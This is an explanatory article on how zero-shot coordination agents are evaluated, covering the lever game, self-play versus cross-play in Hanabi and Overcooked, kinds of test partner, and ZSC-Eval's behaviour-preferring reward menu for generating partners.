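# Evaluating zero-shot coordination: test partners, behaviour-preferring rewards and best-response proximity

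## Why agents that succeed together can fail with strangers

Zero-shot coordination is the ability of a trained agent to cooperate with partners it has never met, without further training or prior agreement. The agents are computer programs trained by reinforcement learning, which means they act, receive a numerical reward, and adjust their behaviour to earn more of it. In a cooperative task, the whole team shares one reward. Designers usually train such a team by having copies of one agent practise together, which often produces a team that plays very well among its own members and badly with anyone else. This weakness is hard to test for because an agent's score depends on the partners in the test, and the designer rarely knows which people or programs the agent will meet in use.

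### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a one-move game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If both pull the same lever, the team receives that lever's reward; otherwise it receives nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1.0 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9. The players have no shared names for the levers, so nothing distinguishes the nine 1.0 levers from one another.

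Suppose one training run ends with both agents pulling lever 3, and a second run, started from different random numbers, ends with both pulling lever 7. Each pair earns 1.0, the most the game allows. If we swap partners, one agent in each new pair pulls 3 and the other pulls 7, so the team earns 0, although each agent does what it did before. If runs settle on the nine good levers equally often, two agents from different runs will match one time in nine, for an expected return of about 0.11.

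Strangers can do much better than that. The 0.9 lever is the only one both players can identify from the payoffs alone, so two players who reason this way will both choose it and earn 0.9 every time. Training for the highest team score never leads agents to that lever, but other-play, a method proposed by Hu and colleagues, does. During training it shuffles the labels of interchangeable actions independently for each player, so an agent gains nothing by relying on "lever 3". In their experiment, over 30 random seeds, ordinary agents reached 1.0 in training and failed with agents from other runs, while other-play agents earned 0.9 in both settings.

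An agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The *return* is the total reward a team collects in an episode. The *ego agent* is the agent under test, and J(ego, partner) is its expected return with a given partner. *Self-play* means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained alongside, while *cross-play* pairs agents that trained separately. If *a* is the agent that pulls lever 3 and *b* the agent that pulls lever 7, then J(a, a) = J(b, b) = 1 and J(a, b) = 0. A *convention*, such as pulling lever 3 or driving on the left, is one of several workable ways to divide or signal a task, and it succeeds only if the partners' choices fit together.

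The *best response* to a partner is the policy that earns the highest expected return with that partner:

BR(partner) = argmax over π of J(π, partner)

The best response to a partner that always pulls lever 3 is to pull lever 3, which earns 1.0. If the partner instead picks at random among the nine good levers, no policy can earn more than 0.11. A low return may therefore be due to the partner rather than the ego agent.

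### Cooperation punishes what competition forgives

Self-play has worked very well in chess, Go and poker, but agents trained this way can fail with unfamiliar partners in cooperative games. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points to a property of two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game may have several equilibria (sets of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone), but they are interchangeable, so neither player is worse off if the two follow different ones. Equilibria in cooperative games are not always interchangeable. The lever game has nine equally good equilibria, but two players who follow different ones score nothing.

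Errors also have different effects in competitive and cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small decision tree. In the competitive version, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but its opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative version, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8, expecting the human to make the best move. The human makes a different move, and the team gets 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

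The effect is large in real games such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players in which each player sees everyone's hand except their own. The deck holds 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack in each colour in ascending order, for at most 25 points. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared information tokens on a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or rank in another player's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. Three wrong plays end the game. Bard and colleagues show that there are too few tokens to identify every card the team needs, so good players use hints to convey more than their literal content, which requires conventions.

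Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with the same self-play method, varying only the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with (self-play) but 2.52 with one another (cross-play). In one cross-play pair, the first agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Adding other-play to the training method raised the cross-play average to 15.32 and left the self-play average almost unchanged, at 23.93.

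They also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. In this small trial, the people averaged 9.15 points with a strong self-play agent and 15.75 with the best agent trained with other-play. The same self-play agent averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. These agents were strangers in the sense that it had never trained with them, but its scores with them made it look like an excellent partner.

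### The objective and its two sets of partners

If a score depends on the partners, a definition of success has to name them. Let D be the distribution of *deployment partners*, the agents or people that the ego agent will meet in use. The zero-shot objective is then to find the policy that maximises expected return over them:

maximise over π: E[J(π, partner)], with the partner drawn from D

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit and benchmark for measuring zero-shot coordination that appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, states the objective in this form, with D uniform over a set of potential partners. For games with more than two players, it averages over all groups of one or more partners that leave at least one seat free, and copies of the ego agent fill the remaining seats.

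The uniform distribution is a convenience, but it substantially affects expected return. An ego agent that always pulls lever 3 has an expected return of 0.9 if nine in ten deployment partners also pull it, but the same policy has an expected return of 0.1 if only one in ten does.

In textbook machine learning, training and test examples come from one distribution, so a system that does well on enough training examples should also do well on test examples. In zero-shot coordination, the training partners depend on the training method. Self-play supplies copies of the agent, and training against a population supplies whatever variety the algorithm happens to produce. The deployment partners depend instead on where the agent is used, and might be a care robot's patients or a robot footballer's team-mates. Wang and colleagues therefore class the problem as out-of-distribution generalisation,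 meaning that the agent must perform on cases drawn from a different source than its training cases. In the lever game, an agent that trains with equal numbers of partners who pull levers 1, 2 and 3 can do no better than choose one of those levers and score a third of a point on average. If its deployment partners pull levers 4 to 9, it will score nothing, and more practice with the original partners will not help.

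Even without further training, an ego agent can adapt to its partner's past moves, but how well this works depends on the partner. Suppose the lever game lasts ten rounds and the agent follows a fixed rule of pulling whichever lever its partner pulled last. With a partner that always pulls the same 1.0 lever, the agent earns at least 9 of the 10 possible points. But if two agents both follow this rule and start on different levers, they swap levers every round and never match.

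A tester usually cannot sample from D, so they need *evaluation partners*, which are policies that stand in for the deployment partners and took no part in the ego agent's training. Each of the usual kinds of evaluation partner represents D incompletely.

### Two meanings of zero-shot coordination

Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" for two different problems. In the original sense, due to Hu and colleagues, several designers build agents that must work together, and they may agree beforehand on a learning algorithm but on nothing more specific. Each designer runs the algorithm separately, producing agents trained for play with strangers. Researchers then evaluate the algorithm by testing whether these agents work together in cross-play.

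The other, older problem is called ad hoc teamwork. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, called for a single agent able to collaborate with unknown team-mates on tasks to which all of them can contribute. To compare two candidate agents, the tester draws a task and a team that can perform it to a minimum standard, replaces a random member with the first candidate and records the score, then does the same with the second. After many repetitions, the candidate with the higher total is judged better. The team-mates need only be competent, which Stone and colleagues define as belonging to at least one team that reaches the minimum expected score on any given task. They need not have prepared to work with strangers, or even know that they are on a team. Stone and colleagues specify in the procedure that the result holds only for the chosen tasks and pool of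 team-mates.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use the lever game to show how far apart the two problems lie. An agent that trains as a best response to a population of self-play agents will spread its choices over the nine 1.0 levers, while an agent built for the original zero-shot problem will always pull the 0.9 lever. The expected returns follow from the rules of the game:

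| Ego agent | With a copy of itself | With a self-play agent from another run | With an other-play agent from another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls one 1.0 lever | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Picks at random among the 1.0 levers | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Always pulls the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The agent that solves the first problem perfectly scores zero on the second, at least with this pool of partners. Each column measures coordination under a different assumption about which partners the agent will meet, so neither is the true measure.

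Researchers have not settled how zero-shot coordination relates to ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which the team-mates' behaviour arises from a reward that is identical for every agent. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) uses the two terms almost interchangeably and notes disagreement about the exact formulation. The original formulation of zero-shot coordination also has a problem. Treutlein and colleagues prove that several incompatible policies can each be optimal under other-play, so separate runs still need an arbitrary rule for choosing among them, which is the kind of arbitrary choice zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid.

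Despite its name, ZSC-Eval tests something close to ad hoc teamwork. It places one ego agent with partners that have their own habits and were not trained to cooperate with strangers. The partners' reward also differs slightly from the ego agent's, which puts them outside the special case that Mirsky and colleagues describe. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, lists ZSC-Eval among the work most closely related to it and adopts its scoring method.

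### The other test environments

Besides Hanabi, three environments recur in this work. The most common is Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game and simplified, with the aim of making coordination hard. Two cooks move about a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever it faces. The original tests lasted 400 time steps.

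The floor plan decides what kind of cooperation a kitchen demands. Carroll and colleagues designed five:

- *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each cook a complete kitchen, but one stands nearer the onions and the other nearer the serving counter.
- *Coordination Ring* makes both cooks travel around a tight loop.
- *Forced Coordination* separates them, so that neither can deliver a soup alone.
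- *Counter Circuit* has a long central counter, and passing onions across it saves carrying them around.

Wang and colleagues kept all of these but the first and added harder kitchens, some with several recipes. The original five are still used, for example in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). However, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues doubt in *OvercookedV2* (2025) that the five test conventions at all.

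*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a three-dimensional football simulator of the same name, with realistic physics. The simulator includes a set of short practice drills called the Football Academy. The relevant drill here is "3 vs 1 with Keeper", in which three attackers start at the edge of the penalty area, the middle one with the ball, and must get past one defender and a goalkeeper. Each player chooses among 19 actions. Rewards are sparse. In the drills used in *Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the team receives +1 for scoring, −1 for conceding, and nothing otherwise. Because there are three attackers, the ego agent may have to coordinate with two different strangers at once.

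Level-Based Foraging is the simplest of the four. Agents move around a grid and collect food. Each agent and each piece of food has a level, and agents can collect a piece only if their combined levels are at least as high as its own, so some pieces need two agents at once. The agents must therefore coordinate on which piece to collect next. *JaxAHT* includes partners that visit the food in a fixed order, partners that choose greedily, and partners that wait for the ego agent, on grids of 7 by 7 and 12 by 12 squares. An ego agent that has learned to lead will do well with the partner that waits, but may stand idle beside a piece it cannot collect alone while the fixed-order partner goes to another.

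## Common choices of test partner and what each leaves out

Testers choose from six usual kinds of evaluation partner, which Wang and colleagues rate as follows:

| Partners | Repeatable | Cost | Unlike training partners | Varied in style and skill | Match deployment partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | no | high | yes | yes | yes |
| Human proxies | yes | medium | yes | no | no |
| Self-play agents | yes | low | no | no | no |
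| Agents from rival methods | yes | low | no | no | no |
| Hand-written specialists | yes | high | yes | yes | yes |
| Random agents | yes | low | yes | no | no |

These ratings are Wang and colleagues' judgements, not measurements. They give the top mark in every column to their own partners, which they train with behaviour-preferring rewards. Several of the ratings also depend on the game and on who does the testing.

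### People

People are the obvious test partners for an agent that will work with people, but they are expensive. In Wang and colleagues' human trial, 145 participants each played 14 one-minute rounds of Overcooked, one with each of seven agents in each of two kitchens, for a little under 59 yuan. A research group can afford this at the end of a project, but not every time it changes a training setting.

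Results from human partners are also noisy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) first tried testing their Overcooked agents with people, but found that players differed so much that only a huge sample would have given a clear result. Even a large trial can miss rare events, such as a partner leaving the keyboard halfway through a game, which will eventually happen if the agent has enough users. People may also behave differently once an agent is in general use, so an earlier trial samples habits that may not last.

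The result also depends on which people take part. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two Hanabi agents with human experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, as partners for a wide range of players. Random usernames and a pause before each of the agents' moves helped hide which players were programs. Both agents scored higher than the experts across all partners, but the experts had a clear lead when the partner was another expert. The groups were small and the standard errors large, so this is only a trend, but it suggests that recruiting from a Hanabi club instead of the general public could reverse the ranking.

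### Human proxies

A human proxy is a policy trained on recorded human play. The usual technique is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict the move a person made in each recorded situation. Once someone has collected the data, the proxy can play any number of games with almost no further effort, and every research group can test with the same proxy.

A proxy can only be as good as its training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, class the standard Overcooked proxy as only a "middle-level" partner because the human data behind it are limited in quality and quantity. A single clone also tends to blend the habits of everyone in the data, so an agent that does well with it has been tested with one rather average partner rather than a range of people.

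Human proxies should improve with more data. For Hanabi, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built proxies from a much larger collection of human games, about 100,000 according to *JaxAHT*. They released only 3,079 of the games, to encourage methods that need little human data, and they keep the proxies on their own evaluation system. Designers therefore cannot train an agent with the partners it will be tested with. The restriction also makes it hard for outside testers to train a best response to a proxy, and without one it is difficult to tell whether a low score is due to the agent or the proxy.

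A tester with less data can train the proxy partly on the task reward. For Level-Based Foraging, *JaxAHT* collected 1,299 games from 180 participants and used human-regularised reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to earn reward while keeping it close to recorded human play. This should produce a more capable partner than cloning alone, although some of its skill comes from the reward rather than the participants' play.

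### Self-play agents and the cross-play matrix

The easiest way to get unfamiliar test partners is to rerun the same training method with new random seeds. Hu and colleagues called this kind of cross-play a "cheap proxy" for a method's potential to coordinate with people.

Suppose a designer runs a method S times on a two-player game. Each run produces one policy for each seat. Let M(i, j) be the expected return when the first-seat policy from run i plays with the second-seat policy from run j. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the standard summary:

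Mean self-play = (1/S) × Σ M(i, i)

Mean cross-play = (1/(S(S − 1))) × Σ M(i, j), over all i ≠ j

Gap = mean self-play − mean cross-play

Here is a matrix for three runs, with invented Overcooked returns:

| | Second seat: run 1 | Second seat: run 2 | Second seat: run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First seat: run 1** | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| **First seat: run 2** | 160 | 200 | 40 |
| **First seat: run 3** | 20 | 0 | 200 |

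The diagonal gives a mean self-play return of 200. The other six entries add up to 420, so mean cross-play is 70 and the gap is 130. Runs 1 and 2 earn 180 in one seating and 160 in the other, so the tester needs both halves of the matrix. In Asymmetric Advantages, where the two cooks have different kitchens, Li and colleagues found that the older methods paired with the human proxy earned about a third as much from the left-hand position as from the right.

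No pair in the matrix earns close to 70. Runs 1 and 2 average 170 together, while pairings with run 3 average 20. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) found the same pattern in a hinting and guessing game, where some agents fell into clusters. Agents from different runs in the same cluster did almost as well together as in self-play, but with agents outside it they earned close to zero. Hu and colleagues also report mean cross-play without the worst run, which would be 170 here. That figure shows whether a single run pulled the average down, but it hides that one run in three was incompatible with the rest.

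The entries are not independent either, since run 3 affects four of the six. In one set of eight runs by Wolski and colleagues, three were noticeably weak. If every run plays every other, at least one of those three is in 18 of the 28 pairings, which can make the method look poor. Wolski and colleagues therefore count only one pairing per run, with another run of the same version, when they estimate the standard error.

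A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores does not prove skill, because the gap is also 0 when no run ever delivers a soup and both scores are 0.

Cross-play between seeds also leaves out differences in implementation, which arise in the original zero-shot problem because each designer writes their own code. Wolski and colleagues imitated these differences by training 22 versions of other-play that varied in network type, learning-rate schedule and other details. They used Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They discarded the eleven versions that did badly in self-play, which seems fair because a designer could spot such a failure without an outside partner. Among the remaining versions, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 with partners from other versions (4.75 to 4.94). New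 seeds were a good substitute for new code in this test, but it covered only one algorithm in one game, and a single team wrote all the versions.

Partners trained from a new random seed may still behave like the old ones. Wang and colleagues trained several populations for Overcooked with maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), which rewards a population for varied actions, and they varied the random seed, training settings and network architecture between populations. They then counted events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and plotted the counts using principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few coordinates. The populations behaved much alike. If an agent trains with one such population and is tested with another, its test partners will be very similar to its training partners, and its score will overstate how well it coordinates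 with unfamiliar partners.

Wang and colleagues show that new seeds add few new habits of the kind they counted, but this does not show that the agents are compatible, because event counts leave out order, timing and direction. Two cooks who circle a ring-shaped kitchen clockwise may pick up as many onions as two who circle it anticlockwise, but a mixed pair will still collide. So although the finding seems to conflict with the Hanabi results, in which separately trained agents could barely play together, both can be true.

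### Agents from rival methods

Instead of training its own method again, a research group can borrow partners from other methods. Lucas and Allen proposed this as a measure in *Any-Play* (2022), along with a training method designed to do well on it. As written by Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, cross-play between methods A and B is:

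Inter-algorithm cross-play(A, B) = E[(J(a₁, b₂) + J(b₁, a₂)) / 2]

Here a₁ and a₂ are the first-seat and second-seat policies from a run of A, and b₁ and b₂ are the same for a run of B. If there are several rivals, the tester can average over them. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) does this and also reports ordinary cross-play. The two measures can differ sharply, as they do for other-play agents in the lever game.

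Li and colleagues used rival agents as "expert" partners when they introduced COLE, a method that keeps adding agents to a population and trains each new one largely with partners that the others find difficult. The test group held one agent from each of four older methods and one COLE agent. The older methods were self-play; population-based training (PBT), in which agents practise with one another; fictitious co-play (FCP), in which the ego agent trains with self-play agents saved at several stages of learning; and MEP. Each agent's score was its average return with the rest of the group. Li and colleagues ran the test with two versions of COLE, one of which had some self-play in its training and one of which had none. These are the results for the Coordination Ring kitchen:

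| Agent | Group with COLE trained without self-play | Group with COLE trained with some self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 132.00 | 133.33 |
| PBT | 106.83 | 158.83 |
| FCP | 142.67 | 144.00 |
| MEP | 130.67 | 124.67 |
| COLE | 118.08 | 166.32 |

PBT rises from last place to second, although the only intended change was to one of its partners. The results have no error margins, so chance may explain part of the rise. Even so, a ranking that shifts this much when one partner changes is weak evidence of how the agents would do with other partners.

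The group also includes a self-play agent, and FCP trains its ego agent with self-play agents. Wang and colleagues argue that if the tester keeps every partner, some methods will be tested with partners like the ones they trained with, perhaps even their own ego agent, but that removing those partners means testing each method with a different set of partners.

The second option, which tests each method only with the other methods' partners, is unfair. Suppose methods A, B and C produce equally good ego agents, and each agent scores 40 with A's partners, which are awkward to work with, and 100 with B's or C's. A then averages 100, while B and C each average (40 + 100) / 2 = 70. A ranks first only because its agent is never tested with A's partners.

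Using one fixed set of partners for all methods removes the second problem but not the first. *JaxAHT* tests every method on the same suite, which includes agents trained with independent PPO (IPPO), a basic form of self-play. COLE was often the weakest method overall but did best with the IPPO partners, probably because its own population resembles them. It would therefore have scored better on a suite with more IPPO agents. The suite also includes partners made by three of the methods that the library compares. Wang and colleagues' benchmark has a similar problem, because one of its methods trains with partners built in much the same way as the test partners.

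### Hand-written specialists, random agents and unit tests

A programmer can avoid some of this overlap by writing the partner's rules directly. For Overcooked, *JaxAHT* includes cooks that stick to particular roles, and for Hanabi it includes rule-based players from earlier research. The tester knows each partner's habits, so a low score is easier to interpret. In Level-Based Foraging, some of the rules are simple enough that a programmer can also write the ideal partner, so the tester knows the best possible return without having to estimate it.

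Hand-written partners are laborious to make because every new game needs new rules, and in a complicated game a programmer may not manage to write a competent player at all. Wang and colleagues rate these partners as matching the deployment partners, but this is true only if the programmer knows who the deployment partners will be and can express their habits as rules.

Random agents are usually untrained networks, so they take almost no compute to produce. They have no conventions for the ego agent to adapt to, so they mainly test whether it can cope without help. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, a high score with a random partner shows only that the agent is self-reliant, while in Forced Coordination even an excellent agent will earn almost no reward.

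Searching for the partner that gives the agent the most trouble may not produce a useful test. Knott and colleagues point out that such a partner could stand at the serving counter and block every delivery, so every agent would score zero.

Knott and colleagues propose unit tests instead, an idea borrowed from software engineering. They place the agent in a particular situation and check whether it does the sensible thing within a time limit. Their suite for Overcooked covers ten kinds of situation in three categories:

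- *State robustness* concerns unusual circumstances, such as a finished soup left on a counter. The agent should pick it up and deliver it, whoever its partner is.
- *Agent robustness* concerns the partner's current behaviour. If the partner insists on delivering a soup and the agent is in the way, the agent should move.
- *Agent robustness with memory* concerns behaviour that shows only over time. If the partner has stopped moving, the agent should notice and take over its work.

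Each situation comes in several variations, because small changes in object positions can alter what a trained agent does. None of the trained agents that Knott and colleagues tested scored above 65%. They also found that starting training games from a wider variety of positions raised an agent's test score but lowered its average validation return. A designer who looked only at average return would have rejected a change that made the agent more robust.

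To check the tests, Knott and colleagues ran them on an agent that plans its moves using human-written rules. It scored 86% on state robustness, 95% on agent robustness and 75% on the memory tests. The memory tests evidently do not measure memory alone, because this agent has almost none. It keeps track only of whether it is stuck, in which case it moves at random.

Unit tests have a more basic limit as a measure of coordination, because Knott and colleagues kept only situations in which the right action is obvious. They dropped the ambiguous situations, which were fairly rare, but conventions matter most when several actions are equally good and the right one depends on the partner. Unit tests of this kind could not include the choice between two levers worth 1.0, for example. They can detect an agent that stands in a doorway, but they provide much less evidence about whether it can fit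 in with a stranger's way of dividing the work.

### Protocols in use in 2026

Papers from 2026 still use most of these partners, often several at once. For example, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains each method with ten seeds and reports self-play, cross-play and the gap between them in the main results. It reports cross-play with other methods in an appendix, and also tests with human proxies and real people.

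In one of Kang and colleagues' tasks, four agents start in the middle of a five-by-five grid and must reach four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained with IPPO earned 990.0 in self-play but 77.4 in cross-play, where FCP earned 236.3. Their proposed method, which trains the ego agent with partners that avoid certain states, earned 982.0 in self-play and 957.2 in cross-play. This is strong evidence that separate runs of the new method can work together, but weaker evidence about strangers in general, because every partner in that cross-play test was trained with the same method as the ego agent.

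The name of a measure does not always show how unfamiliar the test partners are. In one experiment by Ni and colleagues, an agent has to work out what number its partner is signalling, and each partner has its own code. They report the result as inter-algorithm cross-play, although they used the same method, MEP, to produce both the training partners and a separate set of test partners that the agent had not met.

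*JaxAHT* takes more care to keep the sets apart. For most methods, it tries 140 combinations of training settings and picks the best using a validation set of partners that appear in neither training nor the final test. Otherwise, a designer could tune an agent to the test partners even without training on them. The final suite combines hand-written, trained and human-derived partners, though not every game has all three. *JaxAHT* notes that many research groups still design their own test partners and do little to check how varied they are, so scores from different papers are not comparable.

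## Generating test partners with behaviour-preferring rewards

A designer using ZSC-Eval writes a reward for a partner, and reinforcement learning finds a behaviour that earns it, so nobody has to write the partner's rules by hand. For example, a cook that earns extra points for fetching onions will learn to fetch them without being given a route. Wang and colleagues call such a reward *behaviour-preferring* because it adds bonuses or penalties for chosen events to the task reward.

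### The reward and its caps

At each time step, the partner's reward is:

r_w = r + w · φ

Here r is the task reward, which is 20 points per delivery in the basic Overcooked kitchens. The vector φ has one entry for each event on the designer's list, equal to 1 if that event has just happened and 0 otherwise. The vector w holds a weight for each event, so the product w · φ is the sum of the weights of the events that have just happened. For example, a cook with a weight of 10 on fetching onions gains 10 points whenever it takes an onion from the dispenser.

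Wang and colleagues limit w in two ways. No weight can exceed 20 in either direction, and no more than three weights can differ from zero. They use the second cap to rule out unusual behaviour, and they keep r in the formula so that the partner has no reason to sabotage the task. In Overcooked, they also restrict each weight to a short menu:

| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Take an onion from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
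| Take a dish from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
| Pick up a soup | −20, 0, 5, 10 |
| Put an ingredient in a pot | −20, 0, 3, 10 |
| Deliver a soup | −20, 0 |
| Stand still | −0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| Task reward | 0.1, 1 |

They fix the weights for moving about, for putting things on counters and for taking things off counters at 0.

The formula gives r a coefficient of 1, but the last row of the menu also allows 0.1, so in practice the reward is c·r + w · φ, where c is either 0.1 or 1. A rewarded trip to the onion dispenser earns the partner 10 points. A delivery earns 20 points when c is 1 but only 2 when c is 0.1, which makes a single trip worth five deliveries. With the lower coefficient, the task reward does little to prevent sabotage. For example, a cook with c = 0.1 and a weight of 10 on taking dishes could earn more by covering the counters with dishes than by helping to make soup.

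### From a reward to a partner

Each reward r_w drawn from the menu gets its own training run. One player, the future evaluation partner, receives r_w, and the other player (or both others, in the football drill) receives the plain task reward r. All players learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO collects a batch of games, estimates which actions led to more reward than expected, and makes those actions more likely, while limiting how far each update can change the policy. In *independent* PPO, each player learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment.

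Ideally, training ends in an equilibrium. Write J(π, partner | r) for the expected return when reward r is used for the count. For a partner and its team-mate, an equilibrium then meets two conditions:

J(team-mate, partner | r) ≥ J(π, partner | r) for every policy π

J(team-mate, partner | r_w) ≥ J(team-mate, π | r_w) for every policy π

The upper condition defines a best response, so a single run can produce both a test partner and an estimate of the best result possible with that partner.

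Training only approximates an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues expect independent PPO to come close because r_w still guides the partner towards the task. This argument is weaker for a partner with c = 0.1 and a penalty of 20 on some necessary step, because its rewards then differ widely from its team-mate's.

The partner also learns alongside one team-mate, so some of its behaviour is a convention between the two, unrelated to w. For instance, no weight in the menu concerns the direction in which a cook circles a ring-shaped kitchen, so two runs with the same weights could settle on opposite directions.

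After training, Wang and colleagues discard any candidate that cannot complete a delivery with its own best response. This test is easy to pass, and it applies to the pair rather than the partner. Suppose c is 0.1 and the partner earns 0.1 points for every time step it stands still. Another soup adds only 2 points to its reward, the same as standing still for 20 steps, so it may learn to do nothing. It would still pass in Asymmetric Advantages, because its team-mate can deliver soup alone, but it would probably fail in Forced Coordination.

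### A cook that fetches onions but will not cook them

A partner could have a weight of 10 on taking onions from the dispenser, a weight of −20 on putting ingredients in a pot, and c = 1. Wang and colleagues' menu allows this combination, but they do not describe how such a partner behaves. The behaviour below is an illustration inferred from the rules, and it assumes that an event counts only when the partner itself causes it.

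The partner's reward for handling the three onions in a soup depends on where they end up:

| What happens to three onions | Partner's reward |
|---|---|
| Partner fetches them and puts them in the pot; team-mate delivers the soup | 30 − 60 + 20 = −10 |
| Partner fetches them and leaves them on a counter; nobody uses them | 30 |
| Partner fetches them and leaves them on a counter; team-mate cooks and delivers | 30 + 20 = 50 |

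The cook must put each onion down before it can take another. It loses 20 points for putting an onion in the pot and nothing for putting one on a counter, so it should learn to leave onions on the counters. It earns nothing for picking an onion back up from a counter, so it will keep returning to the dispenser.

The best response should leave the dispenser to the partner, collect onions from the counters, fill the pot, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. It should also keep the counters clear, because a partner holding an onion with nowhere to put it will be stuck. An ego agent that has learned to serve while its partner fills the pots would wait with a dish beside an empty pot.

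How awkward this partner is depends on the layout. In Counter Circuit, good players already pass onions across the central counter, and this partner does half of that. No weight specifies which counter it should use, so only its share in the 20 points for a delivery gives it a reason to leave the onions within easy reach.

In Forced Coordination, the left-hand cook has the onions and dishes, while the right-hand cook has the pots and the serving counter. If the partner is on the left, it can never reach a pot, so the penalty has no effect and it looks like an ordinary helpful team-mate. If it is on the right, only it can fill a pot, and it loses 60 points by doing so for a soup that earns it 20. The pair would then deliver nothing, and the filter would remove the candidate.

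### How many rewards the menu contains

The number of possible rewards depends on how the cap of three works. The most natural reading is that it applies to the six adjustable events and not to c, which is never zero. These events have 2, 2, 3, 3, 1 and 2 non-zero options respectively. The count is then:

| Events with a non-zero weight | Weight vectors |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 13 |
| Two | 69 |
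| Three | 191 |
| Total | 274 |

With two values of c, this makes 548 rewards, compared with 1,728 without the cap. One of the 548 has no preferences and c = 1, so it is just the task reward and produces an ordinary self-play agent.

If c took up one of the three places, only two events could have non-zero weights, and the menu would contain 2 × 83 = 166 rewards. Wang and colleagues trained 176 candidates for Coordination Ring alone, so under this stricter reading they must have used some rewards more than once. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also treat c as separate in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, where they allow at most three non-zero preferences and list the scale of the task reward as an additional entry. They add tomatoes to the same menu, which raises the total to 880 rewards by the same method of counting, and they draw 60 of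 these.

Wang and colleagues generated at most 194 candidates, about 35% of the 548 possible.

There are also fewer different habits than rewards. The left-hand cook in Forced Coordination can take onions, take dishes or stand still, but it cannot fill a pot, take finished soup from one or deliver anything, so only three of the six events can affect its reward. Those three have 27 combinations of weights, or 54 with the two values of c, so most of the 548 rewards are duplicates for this cook.

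### Hidden-Utility Self-Play

The idea of giving partners their own rewards came from Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP). Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* to train ego agents to cooperate with people. Wang and colleagues built most of ZSC-Eval on HSP's code.

Yu and colleagues begin with a failure of FCP in a kitchen called Distant Tomato. Onion soup and tomato soup are each worth 20 points, but tomatoes take longer to fetch, so onion soup is the better choice. A soup that mixes the two is worth nothing. Every partner in the FCP training population learned to cook only onions, so the ego agent had no experience of tomatoes. When a person began a tomato soup, the agent added onions and ruined it. The partners differed in their conventions and skill, but they had all learned from the same reward, which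 favours onions.

HSP adds partners with a hidden reward, meaning one that only the partner receives. For each kitchen, Yu and colleagues drew 36 sets of reward weights at random and trained a partner and a team-mate for each set. They then compared the partners by how often various events occurred in their games. Starting with a random partner, they repeatedly added the one that differed most from those already chosen, until they had 18. They trained the ego agent with these 18 partners and another 18 trained on the task reward with MEP.

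The two generators differ in several ways:

| | HSP | ZSC-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the partners | Training an ego agent | Testing an ego agent |
| Weight on the task reward | 0 or 1 | 0.1 or 1 |
| Event weights in onion-only kitchens | −10 to 10 | −20 to 10 |
| Events with non-zero weights | No cap | At most three |
| Candidates per kitchen | 36 | Up to 194 |
| Behaviour compared when choosing among them | The partners' | Their best responses' |
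| Later use of the team-mate | None | Estimate of the best response |

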